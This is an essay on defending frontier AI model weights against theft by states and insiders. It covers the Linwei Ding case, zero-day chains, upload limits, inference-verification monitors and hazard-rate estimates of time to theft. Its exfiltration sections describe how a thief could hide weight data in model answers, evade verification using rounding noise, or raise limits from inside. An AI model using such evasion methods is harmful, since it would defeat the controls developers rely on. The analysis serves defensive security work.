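The real benefit is smaller than the one in the table. The second person may approve requests without reading them, or a recruited employee may invent a convincing reason for her request. Someone who maintains the approval software might be able to bypass it alone. An outside attacker can also take over an honest employee's computer and use her access, though the developer can make this harder by requiring a physical key for each approval.

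### The case of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who stole the chip documents mentioned earlier, has now been tried. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that from May 2022 to May 2023 he copied confidential files on the chips, networking and software of Google's AI supercomputers to his personal cloud account. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded them to his own computer.

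During the same period he was building a career in China. Around June 2022 he was in talks to become chief technology officer of a start-up there, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan, to build systems for training large AI models. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that, according to prosecutors, while he was in China promoting Zhisuan an intern used his Google badge several times to make it look as if he was at the office.

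In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out the espionage convictions because he found too little evidence that Ding had known or intended, when he copied the files, that the Chinese government would benefit. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

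The courts have not so far found that a foreign government recruited Ding, so we can learn little from his case about the resources a state needs to recruit a human source. The case does give some evidence of how easily an insider can operate. In his August ruling, the judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet Ding kept it up for almost a year at one of the world's most technically capable companies. A trained source with professional help would probably have been more careful.

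The sentence was also short enough to weaken the deterrent effect of arrest, even though the judge described a "systematic, brazen effort" and went above the standard range of zero to six months. Economic espionage carries up to 15 years per count, but prosecutors have to prove a link to a foreign government, which a competent intelligence service tries to hide. Developers probably can't rely on the fear of prison to keep insiders honest, so they have to depend more on limiting what any one person can take.

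### From quiet methods to visible ones

An intruder who wants to stay hidden acts as much like a legitimate user as possible, logging in with a stolen password at normal hours and reading only what that account could already read. She may also hide in a router or firewall, because defenders usually can't install monitoring software there. Charrier and colleagues found 14 zero-days in such devices in 2025 and think the true number was higher because the devices are hard to monitor.

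Hardening takes away an intruder's quiet options. If a login works only from one registered laptop, an intruder with a stolen password must also take over that laptop. If the computers that hold the weights run only approved programs, she has to defeat that control before she can install her own. Each of these actions can crash a machine, create an unfamiliar process or produce a request that no employee would normally make, and copying the weights may be the most visible step.

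UNC5221 tried to hide its traces by deleting selected entries from the Ivanti device's logs and altering the script that checks the device for tampering. A developer can counter this by immediately sending logs to a separate machine that the intruder can't reach, where even a gap would be suspicious.

Hardening one part of a system can also push attackers to parts where they are harder to detect. Browsers made up less than 10% of the zero-days in Google's count for 2025, down sharply from 2021 and 2022, while security and networking products made up 21 of the 90. Better browser defences seem to have worked, though Google's researchers also suspect that browser attackers have become harder to observe. A developer that hardens its laptops but ignores its firewalls may get intruders it is less likely to detect.

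### The price of exposure

Governments can punish a state whose operation is exposed. In January 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned a Chinese company and a hacker linked to Salt Typhoon, the group that broke into American telephone networks. Homeland Security Newswire's *Treasury Sanctions Company, Hacker Associated with Salt Typhoon* lists three other Chinese companies that the Treasury had sanctioned in the previous ten months for hacking. The State Department offers up to $10 million for information about such hackers.

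Sanctions can also reach a thief's business partners. In October 2026, Ding's theft led the State Department to sanction Zhisuan, the start-up incubator MiraclePlus and three firms linked to MiraclePlus, on the grounds that MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money. MiraclePlus, which has backed some of China's most promising start-ups, denies investing in Zhisuan and wants the sanctions lifted, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*.

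Expelling diplomats can leave human sources without the people who handle them, because embassies often provide cover for intelligence officers. In April 2021 the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats, partly over the SolarWinds hack. But the other country usually expels someone in return, which makes governments reluctant to do this often.

There is little sign that these penalties change a major state's behaviour. Google attributed five zero-days to Chinese espionage groups in 2024 and at least ten in 2025, after the United States had sanctioned several of their contractors. Sanctions may have little effect on a contractor with no American customers or bank accounts. Nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without the sanctions, but on this record developers have no reason to count on diplomatic punishment.

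Losing access probably matters more to someone stealing AI models. By the earlier formula, a thief who could have taken every model for a year, each after a one-month delay, loses about 70% of the benefit if the developer shuts it out after the first one. That gives the thief a reason to be careful even if its government fears no sanctions.

### When AI finds the flaws

AI may soon make zero-days much less scarce. Finding serious flaws has always taken a lot of expert labour, and an AI system that did this work cheaply would make it easier to replace an exploit once defenders discover it. Attackers have already begun to use AI in their work. In August 2025 the hacker magazine Phrack published an analysis of a state-backed hacker's computer, whose browsing history showed heavy use of AI tools for translating, reviewing and debugging code. TrendAI thinks the hacker was probably working for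 China while imitating North Korean methods. Charrier and colleagues expected AI to speed up the search for flaws and the writing of exploits during 2026, and to help defenders find and fix flaws first.

The same search makes old zero-days less durable. *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a shift from "sparse" to "dense" discovery. Two teams seldom find the same flaw when a few experts search a huge amount of code, but defenders are more likely to find the flaws attackers have been saving when cheap AI systems examine nearly all of it.

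This matters most for attackers who need several flaws at once. The next table gives the chance that outsiders disclose at least one flaw in a chain within a year. The first rate is the one Ablon and Bogart measured, and the second is a hypothetical rate for much denser searching.

| Zero-days in the chain | 5.7% of flaws disclosed per year | 30% disclosed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 30% |
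| 2 | 11% | 51% |
| 4 | 21% | 76% |
| 8 | 37% | 94% |

If each of SL5's eight layers required its own zero-day, a stockpiled chain of eight would have a better than even chance of lasting a year at the old rate and almost no chance at the higher one. The attacker would have to keep finding new flaws, which AI would also make easier. So a state with good models and many engineers might do better than before, while a state relying on a few old exploits would do worse.

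Public data don't yet show which effect is larger. Google's count for 2025 was within the range of 60 to 100 a year seen since 2021, which suggests that AI had not yet caused a surge in zero-day attacks. But that count and Crowdfense's rising offers both predate Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview. The security company AISLE argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that the hardest flaws will stay scarce, because each better tool uncovers another layer of difficult ones. AISLE has a commercial interest in the subject, but its argument fits the long history of automated testing, which keeps finding new flaws in the same programs.

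*Vulnerabilities and exploits* predicts that AI will eventually favour defenders, but only after a rough period in 2026 and 2027, because fixes reach users slowly. Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that AI is shortening the time available to both attackers and defenders. Google's researchers already see less time passing between a flaw's disclosure and its widespread use.

An AI developer is better placed than most to defend its systems, because it can use a new model on them before anyone outside has it and can install updates within days if it accepts the disruption. But it depends on chip makers, cloud providers and equipment suppliers that may be much slower, and the software that runs AI chips has had less scrutiny than most. Having a zero-day exposed is probably a smaller loss to a strong state in 2026 than it was in 2017 when the target is one of these suppliers, and perhaps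 a larger one when the target is a well-maintained system.

Cheaper zero-days don't make people easier to recruit or unusual actions harder to notice. If zero-days keep getting cheaper, developers will have to rely more on small access lists and good monitoring to make theft harder.

### When the attacker is already inside

All of this assumes that the attacker does not already have access. A state that broke into a developer's network two years ago, or into one of its suppliers, may already have spent the zero-days or human sources it needed. New firewalls won't make it spend another zero-day if it still has working passwords and malware hidden inside the network. The most capable attackers RAND describes may have decades of such access to draw on.

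Attackers can also use what they stole in an earlier break-in to find new zero-days. In a 2025 campaign that Google links to Chinese espionage, the intruders targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code. If they obtained source code, they could search it for flaws in the companies' products and use those flaws against customers. An AI developer among those customers could then face a new zero-day that took the attacker very little extra effort to find.

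Unsupported equipment has a similar effect. Ablon and Bogart call a flaw "immortal" if the maker no longer updates the product, because it will never be fixed. One forgotten device of this kind can save an attacker the first zero-day in the chain.

Ablon and Bogart advise defenders to assume that someone has already broken in and to design their systems to contain the damage. For an AI developer, this means putting new barriers between its existing network and the weights. Moving the weights to a newly built cluster with new passwords and few connections does more than hardening the old one, because an intruder in the old network has to break in again. The benefit shrinks if staff reach the new cluster from the laptops they used before, or if the cluster uses equipment from a supplier that the attacker already controls.

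## Slow copying and the chance of being caught

An intruder who reaches the weights still has to copy them out. The weights take up terabytes, so copying them can be the slowest step of the theft, and a developer can slow it further. How much that helps depends on whether anyone notices in time to stop the copying.

### The race after an alarm

For people who guard buildings, as for makers of burglary-resistant safes, delay is most useful after an alarm. Sandia National Laboratories, which helps to protect American nuclear sites, bases its method on the "critical detection point", the last point on an intruder's path where the barriers ahead will take longer to cross than the guards need to arrive. If the alarm is raised after that point, the guards will arrive too late to stop the intruder.

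Schwartau (1998), in *Time-based security explained*, applied similar reasoning to computer networks. In his rule a system is secure if

P > D + R,

where P is how long the protection holds, D is the time needed to detect the attack and R is the time needed to react. In a later article Schwartau takes a jewellery shop as his example. Its window stops a hammer for no time at all, so P is zero. The alarm sounds within a second and the police need about two minutes, which leaves the robbers 121 seconds to grab what they can.

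Because nobody can measure how long a firewall will hold, he assumes that a network's defences, like the shop window, hold for no time at all. If detection takes ten seconds and the reaction nine minutes, an intruder has nine minutes and ten seconds. A 10-gigabit connection can send about 690 gigabytes in that time, most of a one-terabyte model. If the developer limits outgoing traffic to one terabyte a day, the intruder gets less than 1% of the model. The file size and connection speed are known, so here the defender can calculate P, the time the protection lasts.

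A slow reaction can still waste the extra time that slow copying gives defenders. Schwartau mentions that in some organisations just notifying the people on duty takes up to 64 hours, and by then even a thief limited to a terabyte a day would have the whole model.

The same arithmetic applies to the barriers in front of the weights. Suppose a thief needs ten days to cross the gateway into the protected network, four more to reach the weights and one to copy them, and the developer needs three days to shut an intruder out. The developer can prevent a complete copy only if an alarm comes in the first 12 of those 15 days. If copying takes 90 days instead of one, the alarm can come on any of the first 101 days, including the first 87 days of copying.

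### How long the copying takes

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, model a thief who controls the servers that run a model and hides pieces of the weights in its answers to customers. The number of days needed is

T = M/U,

where M is the amount of data the thief still has to move and U is the outgoing traffic the thief can use per day. If the defender has a chance p of noticing on any given day, the thief finishes undetected with probability

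(1 − p)^T.

Brown and colleagues assume that an incomplete copy is worth far less than a complete one, so a thief caught on the last day of copying has mostly failed.

U depends heavily on what the company sells. Their example assumes a 3.6-terabyte model and a thief who controls 200,000 customer accounts and can use a tenth of the data sent to them. With the weights at full size, this gives the following times.

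| What each customer receives per day | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| Ten pages of text | 6,000 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days |
| Text, an image and half an hour of speech | 6 days |
| All of these and half an hour of video | Under 4 hours |

A company that sells speech and video can keep most of the protection shown in the first row by producing them on separate machines that never hold the main model's weights. But Brown and colleagues also found that thieves could make much smaller copies, cutting the time needed from months to days.

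The next table shows the thief's chance of finishing undetected.

| Days of copying | p = 0.1% a day | p = 1% a day | p = 5% a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.5% | 95% | 77% |
| 30 | 97% | 74% | 21% |
| 90 | 91% | 40% | 1% |
| 200 | 82% | 13% | Under 0.1% |

Brown and colleagues set p, the daily chance of detection, at 0.1% because they expect thieves to adjust their activity to stay hidden. At that rate even 200 days of copying usually succeeds, so a traffic limit without good monitoring achieves little against a patient thief. The SolarWinds attackers went unnoticed for about 14 months, which is the average time to detection when p is a little over 0.2%. That is a single case, and those attackers were hiding in ordinary office networks. A server that only answers customers' questions behaves much more predictably, so p could be considerably higher there, although the computing per question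 varies enough to give a thief some cover.

The formula also assumes that the defender stops the thief as soon as anyone notices. If the response takes R days, the thief only has to stay hidden for the first T − R days. With p at 1%, a month-long response raises the thief's chance of completing a 90-day copy from 40% to 55%. If the copying takes only five days, a month-long response comes too late to stop it.

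Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their p stays the same however fast the thief copies, but a thief who sends more data per day should be easier to spot. If doubling the speed doubles the daily risk, the overall risk hardly changes, because the theft takes half as many days. If an alarm is triggered only above a certain daily volume of data, the thief's best choice is to stay just below it, so the developer effectively sets the length of the theft by choosing the threshold.

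Slow copying also makes the stolen model less valuable to a rival. By the earlier formula, a rival seven months behind gets about a third of the full benefit from a copy that takes 90 days. If it also has only a 40% chance of finishing, it can expect 13% of the full benefit, compared with 91% for a five-day copy. For a thief who wants the model for a weapon, slow copying reduces the expected benefit only by raising the risk of detection.

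### Capping the traffic

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) asks whether a developer could set an upload limit so low that its servers never send out as much data as the weights contain. With such a limit, even a thief in full control of the servers couldn't get a complete copy out over the network, and the developer wouldn't need to detect the attempt.

The idea works only if a model's total output is about the size of its weights or smaller. Greenblatt thinks this is plausible for a company's best model. A company that generated far more text with a model than it used to train the model would have done better to spend more on training. The weights of smaller, cheaper models are harder to protect this way because they produce far more text relative to their size.

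Developers could also compress the model's output. A weaker model outside the protected servers, one whose theft the company could accept, would predict what the strong model is about to write, and the protected servers would send only the corrections. Greenblatt hoped for 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, a future model with 100 terabytes of weights could write a short book for every person on Earth and send out only a tenth as much data as its weights contain. At one bit per token, the books would take up as much space as the weights. A small experiment by his colleague Fabien Roger got below one bit per token but suggested that reaching 0.1 would take further measures.

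Greenblatt, who says he isn't a security expert, gave about a 25% chance that such a cap could cheaply force thieves to break the data centre's physical security. He gave about 60% to the weaker claim that limiting uploads is worth real effort even without strong guarantees. He later became somewhat less optimistic because companies had begun to train smaller models. Reasoning models partly offset this change because they write long working notes that the company doesn't have to send to customers.

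Anthropic introduced a looser version, which it called preliminary, in May 2025. It restricts the flow of data out of the computing environments that hold the weights. Unlike a hard cap, it depends on detection, with security systems that can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests a theft. Anthropic expects the limits will eventually be low enough to make it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone notices, even for an attacker who has otherwise significantly compromised its systems. It gives no figure for the limits, so outsiders can't estimate T.

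Anthropic also found that it had to work out how data was leaving its systems before it could restrict the flow, and this improved its detection generally. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits on outgoing data as a step towards keeping the weights on networks with no outside connection, which the company thinks may eventually be necessary.

### Checking the answers

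A thief can still hide data in traffic that the limit allows. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking the model's answers for hidden data. A language model chooses each token partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called the seed. Given the same model, question and seed, a second computer should choose almost the same tokens. A thief who hides data in an answer has to change some of those tokens.

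In one proposed design, a trusted server reruns a random sample of answers and looks for differences. This takes less computation than producing the answers did, because the server can check all the tokens of a finished text at once. Tiny rounding differences leave about 2% of tokens undetermined even on honest servers, and a careful thief can hide data only in those tokens. In tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, the check limited a thief to less than 0.5% of the traffic. For a one-terabyte model on servers that send out a terabyte a day, the copying time would rise from about one day to more than 200.

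A rival seven months behind would gain almost nothing from a copy that took 200 days to make. But a copy a tenth of the size would take only 20 days, so the check protects a large model much better when combined with a low limit on total traffic.

Rinberg and colleagues assume that the checking server is honest, that nobody can alter the logs or predict which answers the server will check, and that the thief has no other way to send data. A thief who controlled the checking server could approve every answer.

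They also left open how to combine weak evidence from many answers. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the simplest use of the earlier method, raising an alarm at the first token it classes as dangerous. This caused false alarms in at least 98% of simulated streams of honest traffic. A security team that received so many would soon ignore them.

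Their replacement keeps a running score of the evidence. The score rises when answers deviate more often than honest answers did in earlier tests, and falls when they don't. An alarm sounds at 200, a threshold chosen to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%, as long as the traffic stays similar to the calibration traffic.

The new method caught every simulated thief who didn't know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 answers. Thieves who did know it could place their changes where honest rounding errors also occur, and some of them went undetected throughout the 250-answer test. Those thieves all sent less than 0.05 bits per token. Even at 0.05 bits, sending one terabyte would take about 160 trillion tokens. Greenblatt quotes a figure from OpenAI's chief executive that the company was at one time generating about 100 billion words a day. At that volume, the thief would need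 all of the company's output for more than three years. Companies now generate more text, and smaller copies would take less time to send, but the limit is still severe for anyone stealing a large model.

Slow copying is enough to steal a password. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that such low rates can still leak small secrets, and some of these give a thief another way to reach the weights.

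### Going around the limit

*Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* points out that weights can leave a data centre only physically or through its internet connection. A limit on internet traffic doesn't prevent physical theft. A person could copy a terabyte in 17 minutes to a portable drive that writes a gigabyte per second, then carry it out in a pocket. Brown and colleagues and Rinberg and colleagues exclude physical theft from their models. Greenblatt mentions drilling through the walls and hiding a small robot in the building during construction.

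Forcing thieves to come in person still helps, because it rules out those who can only work remotely and exposes the rest to guards, doors and alarms, where defenders have long experience of timing their response. Brundage suggests that anyone near the chips should be watched by several people who know exactly what that person is doing.

An insider who maintains the system can also defeat the limit by raising the threshold or adding an exception for a particular destination, and the copying then runs at full speed. In 2025 Anthropic still listed reducing the exceptions and bypasses to its security controls among its next steps. It requires a second person to approve access to the weights, which covers part of this risk, but that requirement would also have to apply to changes in the limit.

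Some copies of the weights never pass through the limited connection. The weights are on the training cluster before they reach any customer-facing server, and later in backups and on research machines. The developer also has to move them between data centres, and a thief who could redirect one of these transfers would get the whole file as fast as the developer's own network allows. Brundage proposes requiring several people to approve every transfer.

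Cloud companies run Anthropic's models in their own data centres, beyond its direct control. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* points out that the company's promise to resist corporate spies includes spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. This argument about Anthropic's promise is not evidence that anyone at those companies has tried to steal a model. But staff at a hosting company may have physical access to the machines, and the controls Anthropic says it requires of such partners, listed in its 2025 report, don't explicitly include traffic limits.

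Greenblatt notes that a thief who controls the servers could use the model without moving the weights, and without the developer's safeguards or monitoring. He considers this less serious than losing the weights, because the thief depends on the developer's chips and loses access once the developer notices. That access could still be enough for someone who needs the model's help with a single attack.

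### Marking the copy

Brown and colleagues tested three ways of altering the weights themselves to make theft harder or easier to trace:

- They trained a small model so that its weights were harder to compress. This raised the thief's costs by only 3% to 10%.
- They kept changing the form of the weights without changing what the model does, so that pieces stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. But they also found a way for a thief to undo this, which worked cheaply on a single layer. Restoring a whole model looked much harder.
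- They added a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that records when and where a copy was made.

The watermark did best. It took a tenth of a second on one chip, and the researchers could still read the full record after training the model further. They didn't test whether a thief who knew about the watermark could remove it.

A watermark doesn't slow a theft, but it can help afterwards. If a stolen copy turns up, the developer can use the watermark to find out which server it came from and when, then close that route before the next model is finished. The watermark could also help a government support sanctions against the thief. But the developer can read it only by getting hold of the stolen weights, and a state could prevent that by keeping its copy on its own computers.

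## Estimating the time until weights are stolen

A developer can calculate roughly how long it takes to copy the weights from the file's size and the connection's speed, but it can't calculate how long a thief needs to reach them in the same way. Researchers have tried to estimate that time for ordinary computers since the early 1990s.

### What researchers have measured

The idea of estimating the time until theft comes from reliability engineering, where engineers estimate how likely a machine is to run for a given time without failing. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed describing security in the same way. They thought the attacker's effort, which combines money, time, skill and experience, was usually a better measure than calendar time, since a system that nobody attacks can stay safe indefinitely. Whether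 a bribe succeeds depends on its size rather than the hours spent on it, and a spy who plants a flaw in a product before anyone uses it has done nearly all her work in advance.

An owner who wants an estimate in months therefore needs to know how likely a given effort is to succeed and how much effort attackers will make each month. Littlewood and colleagues advised studying systems of modest security first, because highly secure ones suffer too few breaches to analyze.

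Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden then ran experiments. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the pilot, in which final-year engineering students attacked a working network of 22 workstations and a file server. The students had ordinary user accounts and physical access to the workstations. The researchers chose computer enthusiasts to make breaches more likely, since without breaches they would have had no data.

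*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses such experiments to divide an attack into three phases. Attackers seldom succeed while they are learning about the system. They succeed much more often in the "standard attack" phase, when they try established methods. Once those run out, they have to invent new ones, and successes become rare again. In the standard phase, the times between breaches followed an exponential distribution, as they would if a breach were equally likely in every hour of work. A later paper puts the average time between breaches at about four hours for a team of two amateurs.

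A state attacking a well-defended AI developer would probably spend most of its time in the third phase, where the experiments do not support a constant rate. It would also have to start without an account on the system.

The later paper is McQueen, Boyer and colleagues (2005), in *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation*. They worked at Idaho National Laboratory and wanted to know how much a set of security improvements helped a small industrial control system. Their formula estimates how long an attacker needs to take over one component, and it averages over three situations:

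- The attacker already has an exploit for one of the component's known flaws. The attack takes about a day.
- The component has known flaws, but the attacker has no exploit ready. Each attempt to find or write one takes 5.8 days on average.
- No known flaw is usable. The attacker has to wait for a new one, and these appear about every 30 days. Turning it into an exploit takes another 5.8 days.

The chance of the first situation is 1 − e^(−vm/k), where v is the number of known flaws in the component, m is the number of exploits the attacker has ready, and k is the number of known flaws in all products, which was 9,447 at the time. McQueen and colleagues assumed that an expert has 450 exploits ready and a novice has 50. If a component has 19 known flaws, the expert has a 60% chance of having a suitable exploit, so the average time is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5.8, or 2.9 days.

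| Known flaws in the weakest component | Expert | Novice |
|---|---|---|
| 19 (before the improvements) | 2.9 days | 55.5 days |
| 11 (after them) | 3.8 days | 79.1 days |
| None (hypothetical) | 21 days | 193.4 days |

The improvements removed 86% of the flaws that a scanner found across the system, but they slowed the expert by less than a day, because the weakest component still had 11 flaws. A companion paper, *Quantitative Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation Methodology for a Small SCADA Control System* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2006), draws the stages of an attack as a graph, so that an owner can look for the easiest path through it. Rencelj Ling and Ekstedt have since updated the formula for control systems in general, in *Estimating the Time-To-Compromise of Exploiting Industrial Control System Vulnerabilities*.

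McQueen and colleagues said that they had not validated their estimates, and that the formula ignores flaws that two components share. The formula fits state attackers even less well. A state with a stock of zero-days doesn't have to wait a month for a new flaw, which would make the 21-day estimate too long. But the formula also leaves out the time needed to hide, cross a divided network and copy terabytes, which would make the estimate far too short.

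*A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System* (Holm, 2014) used real intrusions instead of students or formulas, analysing those detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. The exponential distribution fitted the times to intrusion worse than distributions that allow for many quick intrusions and some very long waits, and computers tended to be compromised faster after each intrusion. One possible reason is that the computers differed, and those with careless owners were compromised repeatedly. Holm's data are much better than the earlier studies', but they cover only detected intrusions on ordinary computers and include no known case of a state stealing a frontier model.

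### A constant chance per month

Without data on such thefts, the simplest approach is to assume a constant hazard rate, h, and see what follows. If the thief's chance of success in each short interval is the same, the weights survive t months with probability e^(−ht). The chance of theft by month t is therefore

1 − e^(−ht),

and the average wait is 1/h months. Routes that work independently add up. To survive, the weights have to escape theft by every route, and multiplying e^(−h₁t) by e^(−h₂t) gives e^(−(h₁ + h₂)t).

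Suppose a state can reach the weights through a supplier at a rate of 2% a month, through an employee at 5%, and through the office network at 8%, all invented figures. The rates add up to 15% a month, so the average wait until theft is 6.7 months. The median wait is shorter, at 4.6 months, because a few very long waits pull up the average. The chance of theft within seven months is 65%.

If the developer closes the office-network route completely, the rate falls to 7%, the average wait rises to 14.3 months and the chance of theft within seven months falls to 39%. Closing the supplier route instead would leave that chance at 60%. As with the control system in Idaho, making many repairs achieves little if none of them closes the easiest way in.

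The rate can also show how much the thief should expect to gain. By the earlier formula, a single theft in month t brings a fraction (1 − t/L)² of the benefit of an immediate one, where L is the owner's lead in months. Multiplying this by the chance that the theft happens at that moment, and adding up all moments from zero to L, gives the expected share:

1 − 2/a + 2(1 − e^(−a))/a², where a = hL.

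Closing the office-network route lowers the rate from 15% to 7%. With a seven-month lead, this cuts the thief's expected share from 27% to 15%, a drop of nearly half, even though the thief still has a good chance of getting the weights in the end.

When the rate is low, the share is about hL/3, so halving the rate nearly halves the thief's expected gain. When the rate is high, halving it helps less. Cutting the rate from 50% a month to 25% lowers the share only from 59% to 40%, because the thief still usually succeeds early. A developer with poor security may have to make several big improvements before the thief's expected gain falls much.

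A fixed delay also helps. If the thief needs two more months after reaching the weights to copy them and get them running, the expected share at 15% a month falls from 27% to 11%. This reduces the share more than closing the office-network route would, and it applies whichever route the thief takes. Doing both would cut the share to about 5%.

### Reading goals as rates

People who set security goals seldom state them as rates, but any goal with a probability and a period implies one. If the chance of theft within t months is P, the rate is

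h = −ln(1 − P)/t.

Greenblatt, who proposed the upload limits, defines "state-proof" security as security against which even a top-priority Chinese effort to steal the weights would have an 80% to 90% chance of failing over two years. A top-priority effort, which he equates with RAND's OC5, is one of the three cyber attacks that matter most to the state that year. His definition implies a 0.4% to 0.9% chance of theft each month from such an effort.

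Dean defines a security level as a 95% chance of defeating an attacker who tries to steal the weights in under two months. This implies a 2.6% chance of theft a month, about three to six times Greenblatt's rate, even though the definition sounds stricter. If the 2.6% rate continued for two years, the chance of theft would reach 46%.

RAND's definition of SL5 specifies neither a probability of theft nor a time period. If "most" top-priority operations fail, up to about half could succeed. If each operation lasts three years, the theft rate from a single operation could be up to 1.9% a month. Two rival states each running one operation would double that rate.

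The next table adds two more pessimistic views to the goals that have numbers. Every row assumes a constant rate and a seven-month lead.

| Goal or belief | Implied rate per month | Chance of theft within 7 months | Thief's expected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt, 90% safe for two years | 0.4% | 3% | 1% |
| Greenblatt, 80% safe for two years | 0.9% | 6% | 2% |
| Dean, 95% safe for two months | 2.6% | 16% | 6% |
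| Even odds of theft within two years | 2.9% | 18% | 6% |
| 90% chance of theft within two years | 9.6% | 49% | 19% |

Responding to Greenblatt's definition, a critic who had worked in formal security said bluntly that nobody should expect to protect a file in use against such an effort for two years. The critic argued that RAND's list of measures does not address many standard spying techniques, and that no company would accept the isolation and supply-chain controls it does include. In the critic's experience, organisations that reject the necessary measures usually adopt a much weaker substitute and treat it as equivalent.

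The objection is serious, but it concerns the risk over two years. If the risk of theft stays constant, someone who is 90% sure that a state will have the weights by then should still give them about an even chance of being safe after seven months. For a developer that mainly wants to protect its lead, the critic and Greenblatt may disagree less than they seem to. The disagreement matters much more for a model that would still be dangerous after two years.

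### Forecasts and the public record

Estimating a rate of theft requires both a probability and a date, but few people publish the two together. *AI 2027* describes a theft in February 2027, but that is one of many possible months, chosen because a story needs a specific date.

Forecasts on public websites have a different problem, because only public evidence can settle a question about theft. Suppose the true rate is 15% a month and one theft in ten becomes public soon afterwards. The chance of a theft within a year is 83%, but the chance of a publicly known one is only about 16%. A well-informed forecaster could give 16%, and a reader could easily mistake that for the chance of any theft.

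The same problem limits what we can infer from the absence of confirmed thefts. The *International AI Safety Report*'s record ends in December 2025, 33 months after the release of GPT-4. If five leading developers had models worth stealing throughout that time, they went 165 company-months without a confirmed theft, leaving aside the early leaks. At a rate of 1.8% per company per month, there would have been a 95% chance of at least one theft. So if every theft became public, the true rate would probably be lower.

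But if only one theft in ten becomes public, the record rules out only rates above about 18% a month, so even the invented 15% would be consistent with it. Bilge and Dumitras studied data that the security company Symantec had collected from computers around the world and found that most zero-day attacks went unnoticed for a surprisingly long time.

### Preparation and waiting

A constant rate implies that past work doesn't help the attacker. After a year of failure, the average remaining wait would still be 6.7 months. That poorly describes an attack with several steps that the attacker has to finish in order.

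Two defences with the same average time to compromise can differ greatly in value. Suppose a thief has to get through four barriers in turn, each taking an average of 1.67 months. The average total is again 6.7 months, but the chance of theft within the first two months is 3%, compared with 26% at a constant rate. The thief's expected share of the benefit falls from 27% to 10%, because early thefts bring the most benefit.

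The advantage shrinks if the thief is already partly inside. A thief who has crossed three of the four barriers by the time the developer finishes the model has only one left to cross. The developer can undo some of this progress by regularly replacing passwords, machines and access lists.

If there is a 20% chance that a state already has access to the weights when the developer completes a model, and the rate of theft is otherwise 7% a month, the thief's expected share rises from 15% to 32%.

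An intruder with access may also choose to wait. Copying a model risks discovery, so a state that expects a much better one in three months could leave the current one alone. The developer would then go a long time without a theft and lose its best model. A low rate of past thefts would be a poor guide to the future rate, because the thief chose the timing.

### A prize that grows

Littlewood and colleagues wanted to separate the strength of a defence from the effort attackers put into beating it. The hazard rate combines the two, so it can rise even if the defence doesn't change. A state might replace the routine team targeting an AI company with its best specialists after the company announces a breakthrough. If the rate starts at 5% a month and doubles every six months, the chance of theft within a year is 73%, compared with 45% at a constant 5%. Greenblatt similarly said that developers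 might need even stronger security soon after reaching his standard, to resist an unprecedented effort.

Attackers also respond to what the defender does. In the earlier example, the attackers working on the office network wouldn't give up when the developer closed that route. If they moved to the other two routes and kept half of their former chance of success, the total rate would be 11% instead of 7%. The thief's expected share would be 21%, so about half of the apparent improvement would disappear.

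### Shared weaknesses

Routes and barriers are rarely fully independent. Suppose a thief has a 20% chance of getting through each of four layers within seven months. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting through all four is 0.16%. Now suppose all four rely on the same login system, which the thief has a 5% chance of taking over. The total chance rises to about 5.2%, more than 30 times as high, and nearly all of it comes from the shared system.

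Whether layers fail independently matters particularly at RAND's upper levels, which call for four and eight independent layers. Multiplying eight small probabilities gives a tiny number, but it is valid only if the layers are in fact independent. A single administrator, supplier or software library that can affect several layers may account for most of the real risk.

### Guesses in place of data

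The rate is usually a guess, and averaging different guesses can mislead. Suppose a developer thinks its true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 29% a month. The chance of theft within seven months is then 47%, the average of the 7% and 87% that the two rates imply. Using the average rate of 15% would instead give 65%, which is too high. A mixture of rates like this also produces Holm's pattern of many quick intrusions and some very long waits, even if each system's rate is constant.

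If the seven months pass and the developer can be sure that no theft occurred, the probability of the lower rate rises from 50% to 88%. This is the best kind of evidence a developer can get about its own security, but it requires being able to notice any theft. A developer that would notice only some thefts should raise the probability much less.

Developers could get better data by recording how much effort hired attackers need. Many companies already pay specialists to break into their systems, but Olovsson and colleagues pointed out that these teams usually look for weaknesses rather than gather data for predictions. A developer could ask each team to log its hours and methods, and could start some teams inside the network to time each barrier separately. It could then replace invented rates with measured ones for attackers of roughly that skill.

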